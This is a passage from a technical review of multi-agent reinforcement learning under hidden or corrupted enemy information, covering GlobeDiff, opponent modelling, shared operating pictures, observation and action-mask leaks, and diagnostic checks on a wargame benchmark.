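Yang and colleagues prove two limits on GlobeDiff's error. Both assume that the noise predictions have a mean squared error of at most δ², and that the prior's codes differ from the ideal ones by a divergence of at most κ. The first limit is

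average of ‖ŝ − s‖² ≤ 2W² + 4 Var(s | x), with W² ≤ C₁Kδ² + C₂κ

*W* measures how far the distribution of generated states is from the true one, *K* is the number of denoising steps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Var(s | x) is the variance in the true state that remains once the observations are known, which training cannot reduce. In the ridge example, this variance is 9. A perfect generator has *W* = 0 and an average squared error of 18, while the bound is 36. The bound is therefore valid but loose, and it does not show that sampling has a smaller error than a single guess.

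The second limit applies when the possible states form roughly bell-shaped clusters that are far enough apart. A generated state then lies close to the centre of one cluster. That cluster may be the wrong one, since a candidate with the chariot in row 3 satisfies the theorem even if the chariot is in row 9. The proof also assumes that errors in different denoising steps are uncorrelated, and its constants grow with the number of clusters. For a fixed δ, both limits get worse with more steps, but in the experiments the reconstructions became more accurate as Yang and colleagues raised *K* from 1 to 8.

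### Which gains come from inference and which from sharing?

Yang and colleagues tested GlobeDiff on the StarCraft maps from which they had removed enemy type and health. They compared it with MAPPO alone and with six other additions to MAPPO, using three training runs each:

| Addition to MAPPO | What it does |
|---|---|
| Learned Belief Search | predicts the hidden information piece by piece from an agent's history |
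| Dynamic Belief | predicts the changing policies of other agents from recent histories |
| CommFormer | learns which agents should exchange messages |
| Simple network | takes GlobeDiff's place and predicts one state |
| Variational autoencoder | takes GlobeDiff's place, with an encoder and decoder like those of Belief-I2Q |
| Joint observations (SMACv2 only) | gives each policy all teammates' observations directly |

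GlobeDiff did better than the first three on most maps and better than the last three on the hardest ones. The simple network and the autoencoder did not significantly improve on MAPPO on most maps. GlobeDiff's results got worse when Yang and colleagues removed the prior network, but changing the size of the diffusion network made little difference.

On the original SMAC maps, each agent reconstructs the state from its own current observation and the three before it. It receives nothing from its teammates, so the gain of 8 to 35 percentage points over MAPPO comes from inference. The largest gain is on the map with eight zealots. Four observations are too few to count every hit on a zealot, so the model probably relies on indirect evidence such as unit positions.

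On the SMACv2 maps, GlobeDiff takes every teammate's current observation as input. Its agents gain 5 to 17 points over MAPPO agents that share nothing, but this gain combines the effects of sharing and inference. The comparison with agents given joint observations partly separates the two. Those agents did worse than ordinary MAPPO on some maps, so sharing alone does not explain GlobeDiff's gains. GlobeDiff was not tested on SMACv2 with only a single agent's observations, so how much an agent could infer there by itself remains unknown.

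GlobeDiff also has a weakness that may not show up on these maps. To save computation, Yang and colleagues train the policy on the true global state and give it the reconstructed state only during play. The policy therefore learns to act when nothing is hidden and, like the teacher in the game with the loaded gun, never learns to look first. GlobeDiff's sampled guess about the gun would be right only half the time, so the policy would score no better than the student that copied the teacher.

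If two shooters on the same team each draw their own guess about which of two enemies is weak, they lose the benefit of a shared habit such as always shooting left. GlobeDiff should therefore do best when the agents' observations nearly determine the state, and worst when the agents ought to scout or agree on a convention.

### Predicting where the enemy is going

The methods so far infer facts that the simulator records, which do not include an opponent's intentions. POAC's global state contains the blue tank's hexagon and timers but not its destination, so a model trained to reconstruct that state would not learn to predict the destination.

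*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) describes a model that infers where an opponent is heading in a game where two players race to collect food on an 11 × 11 grid with walls. Each player sees only 2 or 5 cells in every direction. One map has five pieces of food close together in the centre, and the other has seven, spread out behind walls. The model reads up to 50 past observations and the changes between consecutive ones, and produces a heatmap of the probability that the opponent is heading for each cell. A Q-value network takes this heatmap as an additional input.

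After each game, the algorithm uses the recording to label every step for training. The label is the location of the next food the opponent collected, or the opponent's final position if it collected no more. The algorithm spreads each label slightly over the neighbouring cells, so that a near miss is penalised less than a distant one. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the model on games between scripted players first, because otherwise the early heatmaps were noise and the Q-value network learned to ignore them permanently.

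The baseline was an otherwise identical agent without the heatmap. Both agents trained against a "greedy" script that heads for the nearest food. Two equally good players would each collect half the food on average, which is 3.5 pieces on the spread-out map. On that map, with a learning update that uses the rewards of three steps, the heatmap agent reached 95 to 99.9 per cent of this share and the baseline 77 to 88 per cent. With the ordinary one-step update, the baseline often learned very poorly. All three of its runs on this map with 5-cell sight ended at 37 to 46 per cent. The heatmap agent did not collapse in any run.

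### The blindfold test

The heatmap could have helped by making training steadier or by giving the agent useful predictions during play. To separate these effects, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heatmap with zeros when the trained agents played. The table shows how many more pieces of food the agent collected per game than the baseline, with the real heatmap and with zeros. The tracker is a script that sees the whole map and races to the food nearest the learning agent.

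| Map | Opponent | Sight | Update | Advantage | Advantage when blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | greedy | 2 | three-step | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Spread out | greedy | 5 | three-step | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Spread out | greedy | 5 | one-step | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Spread out | tracker | 2 | three-step | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Spread out | tracker | 5 | three-step | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Spread out | tracker | 5 | one-step | +1.13 | +0.87 |
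| Dense | greedy | 2 | one-step | +0.57 | +0.53 |
| Dense | greedy | 5 | one-step | +0.07 | −0.09 |

Petran and Edelkamp tested a blindfold, which takes away the agent's predictions, on the spread-out map. With three-step updates, it removed the whole advantage in five of six cases, so the agent was evidently using its predictions in play. With one-step updates, more than half of the advantage remained in most cases. That remainder must come from steadier training, which left the agent with a better policy.

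The test overstates the value of the predictions. In the first row, the blindfolded agent did worse than the baseline, which never had a heatmap. Losing the predictions should not make an agent worse than one that never had them, so some of the drop probably comes from the all-zero input, which the agent had not seen in training. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge this. They also note that each setting has only three training runs, and that the differences between runs are sometimes as large as the effect.

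The advantage shrinks or vanishes under three conditions:

- **The opponent reacts to the learner.** A greedy opponent's destination depends on food and walls, and its movements reveal it. The tracker's destination depends on where the learner is, which the learner already knows.
- **Food is plentiful.** On the dense map, losing one race costs little because another piece is close by. Wherever the baseline trained well, the advantage was at most 0.23 pieces.
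- **Sight is good and the agents keep track of positions.** When both agents also had a belief map of positions, the advantage over the baseline fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with 5-cell sight, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with 2-cell sight.

The baseline lacked the observation history that the heatmap model uses, so part of the heatmap model's advantage may come from memory in general rather than from predicting goals.

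By these conditions, opponent modelling may help more against some of the wargame's scripted opponents than others. The rushing opponent always heads for the centre of the map, and even a reactive policy can memorise that. Predicting where the ambusher will take cover might be worthwhile on a large map with long stretches out of sight, provided that its choice varies from game to game.

### Pooling what teammates have seen

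When a teammate has seen something, it is easier for an agent to be told about it than to infer it. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained agents to combine messages into a common operating picture, the military term for a single shared view of the battle. Each agent forms this picture by reconstructing the global state with itself at the centre.

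Each agent compresses its own observations and actions into a short message for teammates within range. The receiving agent combines the messages, updates a recurrent memory and decodes it into an estimate of the whole state, but keeps its own observations for anything within its sight range. Training adds two reconstruction errors to QMIX's usual error, one for the agent's own observation and one for the true state. To reduce them, the messages have to carry information about the battle, whereas agents that learn messages from reward alone can settle on any private code.

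Yu and colleagues tested the agents from starting positions not seen in training. On two of the three SMAC maps, a flying scout has to find enemies for ground units. The table gives win rates in per cent. One version of QMIX also receives the true state during play. Messages in NDQ do not have to describe the state.

| Map and starting positions | QMIX | QMIX with true state | NDQ | Common picture |
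|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scout and 10 banelings against 1 roach** | | | | |
| Training | 63 | 97 | 89 | 98 |
| Test 1 | 60 | 94 | 69 | 96 |
| Test 2 | 38 | 56 | 19 | 69 |
| Test 3 | 28 | 60 | 0 | 71 |
| **Scout and 2 roaches against 4 reapers** | | | | |
| Training | 51 | 87 | 80 | 88 |
| Test 1 | 47 | 78 | 43 | 78 |
| Test 2 | 23 | 49 | 22 | 61 |
| Test 3 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| **3 stalkers against 5 zealots** | | | | |
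| Training | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Test 1 | 63 | 16 | 0 | 13 |
| Test 2 | 94 | 75 | 81 | 96 |
| Test 3 | 89 | 52 | 19 | 81 |

On the scout maps, the common picture clearly helps, and NDQ's private messages fail badly in unfamiliar positions. Better information can help a lot on these maps because most of the team cannot see the enemy. On the first map, Yu and colleagues raised plain QMIX's win rate in training positions from 39 to 99 per cent by lengthening the agents' sight range from 5 to 30.

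Yu and colleagues report that their method wins significantly more often than the others in eight of the nine unfamiliar starts, but their detailed results put it first in only five. On the map with stalkers and zealots, plain QMIX without messages beat it in two of the three tests, once by 50 points. An inaccurate picture of what is hidden cannot fully explain the poor results, since QMIX with the true state also fell from 100 to 16 per cent in Test 1.

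Much of the gain on the scout maps also comes from giving the agents the complete global state at the start of each game, including the enemy's position, rather than from communication. Plain QMIX and NDQ agents don't receive this information, which remains correct because the enemies on these maps mostly stay where they are. When Yu and colleagues blocked all messages during the test games, the agents on the scout maps did as well or only somewhat worse. In Test 2, against zealots that move, performance fell by about 20 per cent.

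The picture sometimes contained units that were not there. On the first scout map, these phantom units appeared only outside an agent's own sight range. Most were units that had already died, and they disappeared after a few steps. Messages can also be very short. Cutting them from 32 numbers to 4 lowered the win rate on that map from 70 to 62 per cent in Test 2 and from 71 to 63 per cent in Test 3.

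Sharing information cannot reveal an attribute that no teammate has evidence about, but it would solve the earlier case in which the red infantry had watched a blue chariot for ten steps and the red tank had only just come within view. The infantry would need to send only three numbers: the chariot's id, its hexagon and how long it has stood there. The wargame has no channel for such messages, so adding one would change the benchmark's rules as well as the agents.

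## What can a trained policy rely on when enemy data are withheld or wrong?

The wargame's observation does not include how much damage an enemy tank does, but an agent can learn this for each type of enemy over many games. A policy can therefore learn a fact left out of the observation, through the reward, the action mask or the layout of the observation itself. This helps the agent as long as the enemy is the same as in training. If the enemy has changed, the agent may have no input that shows the change.

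### Facts learned from the reward

In the standard variant of the WarGame Challenge, a red tank can fire at every step, so the blue team loses an average of 0.96 points of reward for each step that one of its chariots is in the tank's range. The Q-value update includes this loss in the chariot's Q-values. Since the agent's inputs include the enemy's type and hexagon, its network can learn to connect the loss with tanks up to seven hexagons away. The network's weights then store the tank's strength. This follows from the reward rule and the unit tables that Yao and colleagues published, though nobody appears to have examined a trained wargame policy to confirm it.

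Ellis and colleagues trained SMAC agents that won on many maps without observing any enemy, so the reward must have taught them where the enemy would be. *SMAClite* (2023) helps to explain how. SMAC's designers describe the enemy as StarCraft's built-in AI at the "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* tested this by running randomly acting agents against the enemy on three maps, changing the difficulty level but not the random seed. The rewards were the same to at least ten decimal places. It then removed the AI player from the game altogether. It concluded from these tests that the enemy units follow a single, unchanging order written into each map file, which sends them towards a point, usually the agents' starting position, and has them attack on the way. A SMAC team can therefore rely on the enemy to come to it, although no observation includes the enemy's orders.

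### What the mask, the slots and the zeros reveal

Ellis and colleagues removed the action mask from their harder mode of SMAC because of a documented leak through it. In the wargame, the mask should reveal much less, because an agent's own attack field, reload time and stop time already determine which shots are legal. The mask would matter only if a developer deleted some of those fields to make the game harder, since the list of legal shots would still reveal the deleted facts to the agent.

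The order in which enemies are listed can also reveal their types. Yao and colleagues list enemies by id, and each side has one operator of each type. If the settings give the blue chariot the same id in every game, which is likely but unconfirmed, its place in the list identifies it as a chariot. This helps only with enemies out of an agent's view, because the observation already includes the type of any enemy in view. If only the red infantry sees the blue chariot behind a ridge, the red tank's agent can identify it from the position of the switched-on entry in the infantry's sight field.

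This leak may have affected one of the StarCraft experiments on hidden attributes. Yang and colleagues hid enemy type and health from agents in SMAC, where the units are the same in every game. If the enemy slots also keep their order, the agents could still learn which slots hold stalkers and which hold zealots. In that case, most of the harm on the original SMAC maps came from hiding health. SMACv2 draws its unit types at random, so agents can't learn them from slot order.

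Zeros cause the opposite problem, because a single number can stand for several facts. The two papers do not specify what value fills the slot of an enemy that is destroyed or out of sight. If it is zero, the health value is correct for a destroyed enemy but wrong for a hidden one. Sometimes the agent can work out which it is. A tank with 6.4 health points cannot be destroyed in one step, since three red operators take off at most 3.5, so if its slot changes to zero, it must have gone out of sight. A chariot with 1.2 points left could have been destroyed or gone out of sight.

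The same zero filler would affect the two sides differently. Blue's colour code is 1, so a red agent can tell from the colour entry whether the enemy is in view. Red's code is 0, the same as the filler, so a blue agent has to rely on health or position instead. A reload time of zero means the gun is loaded, so if a developer added enemy reload timers to the observation and filled the gaps with zeros, every unseen gun would be marked as ready to fire.

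### A tank that hits harder than the one in training

The asymmetric variant of the WarGame Challenge contains two kinds of tank that an enemy cannot tell apart by their type and health:

| | Ordinary tank | Stronger tank |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a tank or chariot | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Chance of damaging a tank or chariot | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average damage per shot | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Damage to infantry | 0.6 | 0.8 |
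| Chance of damaging infantry | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average damage per shot | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Health, speed, sight and attack distances | same | same |

The paper is inconsistent about which side has the stronger tanks. Its text gives blue five operators with reinforced attack, but its unit table gives the five operators and the stronger tanks to red. The table fits the results, since red won at least 96 of 100 games in all 12 pairings when Yao and colleagues played scripted opponents against each other.

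In this variant every red tank is strong and every blue tank is ordinary, so a tank's colour shows its strength. But suppose a blue team trains in the standard variant, where red's tank is ordinary, and a developer then raises that tank's damage to 1.5 in the settings file. The tank's colour, id, type and starting health do not change, so blue's first observation of it is exactly the same as in training.

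The change can reverse the right decision. In the standard variant, a blue chariot deals an average of 1.05 points of damage per step to a tank in range. The ordinary tank deals 0.96 back, so blue comes out 0.09 points ahead in each step of mutual fire. The stronger tank deals 1.20, which leaves blue 0.15 points behind. A chariot that learned in training to exchange fire with the ordinary tank will keep doing so against the stronger one, and will lose more health than it takes away.

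The first hit can show whether a red tank is the stronger kind. If the tank is the only enemy in range, a loss of 1.2 points means that it is ordinary and a loss of 1.5 means that it is strong. A miss reveals nothing, because both kinds hit equally often. If a red chariot is also firing, a loss of 1.5 is ambiguous, since a chariot's hit takes off the same amount. Suppose that the tank and the chariot each fire once at the same target, and that the tank is equally likely to be either kind. A strong tank then produces a total loss of exactly 1.5 with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. An ordinary tank produces it only if it misses and the chariot hits, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A loss of 1.5 raises the probability of a strong tank from 50 to 73 per cent. If the target is infantry, a strong tank, a chariot and an infantry unit all take off 0.8, so only a loss of 0.6 is conclusive.

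To use this clue, a policy needs memory and training against both kinds of tank. A reactive agent, which has no memory, can sometimes infer the size of a single hit from its remaining health, but the total soon becomes ambiguous, because five hits of 1.2 and four of 1.5 both add up to 6. A recurrent policy trained only against ordinary tanks has never been rewarded for telling the two kinds apart, so nothing in its training would teach it to treat a loss of 1.5 as a warning about the tank.

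The benefit of memory is modest in this example. Suppose the chariot can exchange fire with the lone tank for at most five steps, or stay out of range and score 0. If the tank is equally likely to be ordinary or strong, an exchange is worth −0.03 per step on average, so a policy that cannot tell which type it faces should stay away. A policy with memory can fight until the first hit, then continue if the tank is ordinary and withdraw if it is strong, which earns about 0.13 points on average. A few hidden constants of this size may hardly change the win rate, but a tank that destroyed a chariot in two hits certainly would.

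### Learning under corrupted data

The stronger tank misleads an agent even though all of the agent's observations are correct. Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, studied observations that are wrong. Their benchmark, MessySMAC, modifies the original SMAC maps. The simulator has a 15 per cent chance of flipping the sign of an observation's measured values, and the units take 10 random steps before the game officially starts, during which the enemy can attack them.

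The harm from flipped signs depends on whether all the values in an observation flip together or each flips separately. The description seems to mean that they flip together. In that case, an agent could in principle learn to flip them back, because health can't be negative and a value such as −0.64 reveals the error. If each value flipped separately, an enemy on the left could appear on the right with nothing to show that the position was false. Zeros stay zeros either way, so the noise never makes an absent enemy appear.

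Phan and colleagues raised the flip probability and the number of random steps, and either change lowered win rates for every method they tested this way. MAPPO was especially affected. After 2 million training steps, it won between 61 and 90 per cent of games on five of the six original maps, but it made notable progress on only one of them in MessySMAC. The agents trained under the noise from the start, so these results measure how hard it is to learn from bad data, not how a team reacts when good data suddenly turn bad.

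Phan and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to training with the true state, which contains none of the noise that the agents face. They illustrate this with a standard puzzle in which two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Each agent loses 1 point by listening, which indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If both open the safe door, the team gets 20 points, and if both open the tiger's door, it loses 50. Suppose the tiger is on the right, but one agent has heard it on the left and the other on the right. The two reports cancel out, so opening the same door together is worth (20 − 50)/2 = −15 on average, which is worse than the −2 for both listening again. But a value function that receives the true state gives both agents opening the left door a value of 20.

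AERIAL gives QMIX's mixing network the agents' memories instead of the global state. On a four-step version of the puzzle, it averaged about 0, while the methods trained on the true state averaged about −15. The best possible score is 4.8. AERIAL also did best on all six MessySMAC maps. This suggests that a global state with exact enemy data may be a poor training aid for the wargame if a developer also makes the agents' observations unreliable.

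### Enemies and teammates that change after training

Changing how the enemy behaves can hurt performance more than noise does. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) trained MAPPO and QMIX teams in SMAX. The teams won almost every game against the default opponent, but their win rates fell sharply when the opponent used a different strategy. Teams trained against several strategies and starting distances still won only about 20 per cent of games under new conditions, compared with about 60 per cent under the conditions they had trained on.

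An agent would need memory and varied training to recognise the stronger tank. Kim and colleagues also gave MAPPO a network that summarises an agent's history into a guess about the current conditions, but it narrowed the gap only slightly. They explain this by saying that recognising an opponent does not show a team how to respond. Their own method, LEICA, trains a model of how the enemy responds when the team's units move, then adds a reward for changes that influence that response and matter for the team's score. They report that it improves results against both familiar and unfamiliar strategies. The wargame example is easier in one respect, because a chariot has already learned to withdraw from a strong tank. It would become harder if the tank's strength in play fell outside the range used in training.

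Teams can also be prepared for trouble by attacking them during training. The training algorithm in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) randomly splits a SMAC team into two groups at the start of each game. It then zeroes out the numbers that reveal most to one group about what the other is doing, measured by mutual information. Sometimes it also replaces a group's actions with ones as unrelated as possible to the other group's.

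The resulting teams performed better than eight alternatives, including ordinary QMIX, on six SMAC maps. The tests included attacks the teams had not trained against, reduced starting health, and one or two disabled teammates. Some of the alternatives did well against the attack they had trained on but poorly against another. Teammates also learned to cover for each other, with a healthier marine moving to the front when another became vulnerable.

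The kind of corruption mattered too. The table shows win rates with one disabled teammate, averaged over five training runs:

| Replacement for the selected numbers in training | 8 marines a side | Mixed infantry with a medic |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 88.4 ± 3.3 | 88.7 ± 7.2 |
| Random noise | 78.1 ± 13.3 | 71.9 ± 22.1 |
| Noise chosen to mislead the network | 38.5 ± 7.4 | 77.6 ± 3.6 |

Lee, Kang and colleagues explain that zeros remove the information completely, whereas noise leaves some of it in place. A simpler reason may be that SMAC agents receive no data on a dead or distant teammate, so a teammate hidden behind zeros probably looks much like a disabled one, and training with zeros resembles the test. These experiments also corrupt what agents know about each other and leave the enemy's data intact, nearly the reverse of the wargame.

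Training with missing inputs can make a team perform worse when nothing is missing than when much is. Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, simulated a swarm of 25 drones attacking a defended target. The drones pool their observations through radio links, and one version of the training cut a growing share of those links as it went on. That team succeeded in 35 per cent of missions when all links worked and in 62 per cent when three quarters were cut. A hand-written controller succeeded every time. Possibly the trained team had become unused to an intact network by the end of training. The evidence is weak, because each figure averages five training runs, with standard deviations of 31 and 27 points, and MAPPO without this training also improved slightly when links were cut, from 27 to 35 per cent.

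A team that withstands one kind of disturbance may not withstand another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They disturbed observations, actions and physical constants such as mass, either mildly for all agents or strongly for one. Teams that cooperated better also coped better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. A team that withstood altered actions from all its agents could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. These are not combat tasks, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that a team that succeeds with missing data would also cope with a stronger tank.

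None of these experiments changes the strength of an enemy's weapon without changing its appearance, so the tank example remains untested in combat games.

### Checks that a developer can run

A developer with a trained wargame team can find out what its policies depend on by changing one thing at a time:

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a withheld field and retrain | More wins | The fact is useful, or having it as an input makes learning easier |
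| | No change | The agents do not need the fact, or they already infer it |
| | Fewer wins | The extra input makes learning harder |
| Blank or shuffle a visible field in play | Fewer wins | The policy reads the field |
| | No change | The policy ignores it, or another input carries the same fact |
| Replace the mask with one rebuilt from the observation | Fewer wins | The simulator's mask revealed something extra |
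| Remove the mask altogether | Fewer wins | The network never learned which actions are legal |
| Change a hidden constant | Fewer wins than a team trained on the new value | The policy has the old value built in |
| | As many wins as that team | The agents adapt in play, or the constant does not affect the best choice |
| Swap in teammates from another training run | Fewer wins | The agents depend on the habits of their own run |
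| | No change | They coordinate through what they observe, or every run learns the same habits |

Revealing a withheld field takes more computing time than the other checks. Five training runs with the enemy's stop time and five without would take 360 to 400 hours on the graphics card that Yao and colleagues used. Both versions should have inputs of the same length, with a constant in place of the withheld number, so that network size does not affect the result. Yao and colleagues tested with 32 games at a time, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 9 percentage points. With 1,000 games, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

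If revealing the stop time makes no difference to recurrent agents, the developer can repeat the comparison with reactive agents, which cannot count how long a chariot has stood still. If the stop time helps the reactive agents, the recurrent agents were probably inferring it.

Blanking a field during play is easy, but a blank is rarely neutral. A zero in the type field means "tank", and Petran and Edelkamp's blindfolded agents may have performed worse partly because they had never received an all-zero input. Shuffling is safer. For instance, the developer can replace an enemy's health with that of an enemy of the same type in another recorded game, which gives a plausible but wrong value. If two inputs carry the same information, the developer has to disturb both. Shuffling the type field might do no harm if the agents infer the type from the enemy's slot. To test for that, the developer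 can reorder the enemies and rearrange the sight fields, attack fields and shooting actions to match. This removes no information, so if the team wins less often, its policies depend on the order.

**Removing the mask** can break a policy even if it uses no hidden information. A mask hides illegal actions from the learning algorithm, so the network never has to learn when an action is legal. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2026) trained agents with a mask in Craftax, a single-player survival game with 43 actions. Three kinds of network scored 30, 38 and 46 points with the mask, and all three scored −0.9 without it. Huang and Ontañón (*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2020) had earlier tested removing the mask after training.

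Training without a mask from the start has a different drawback. Each time an agent tries an illegal action, training makes that action less likely, and because all situations share the same network, it becomes less likely everywhere. In Craftax, the probability of going down a staircase while standing on one fell from 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames, before the agent had learned what stairs were good for. Zabounidis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of such an action in a situation the agent has not yet reached is at most

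e^(−K) / n

where *n* is the number of actions and *K* grows with each training step that pushes the action down. Shooting could suffer in the same way on the wargame's largest maps, where a legal shot is rare.

Their remedy keeps the mask during training and also teaches the network to predict which actions are legal. The predictions then replace the mask in play. With the most capable network, this scored 43 points, about the same as an agent trained without a mask. In the wargame, the network may not need to learn these predictions, because the agent's own fields should be enough to rebuild the list of legal shots exactly. If a team plays as well with the rebuilt mask as with the simulator's, the simulator's mask was not leaking anything.

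A developer can test whether a policy relies on a hidden constant, such as a tank's damage, by changing it. Raising the damage by 25 per cent makes the game harder for any team, so a lower win rate alone does not show that the policy relies on the old value. The developer also has to train a team against the stronger tank and see how much better it does. Weakening the tank is useful too, because a policy that overestimates its enemy may win more than before and still be too cautious. Li and colleagues drew 50 sets of physical constants from a range and reported the worst result, which is a stricter test than changing a single value.

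**Swapping teammates** between training runs requires no further training if the developer has already done several runs. With five runs, 60 of the 125 possible teams have two operators from one run and a third from another. The developer can group these 60 by which operator comes from the other run. If teams win as often as the original teams when the infantry unit is swapped in, but less often when the tank is, the infantry and the chariot are probably relying on the behavior of the tank they trained with.
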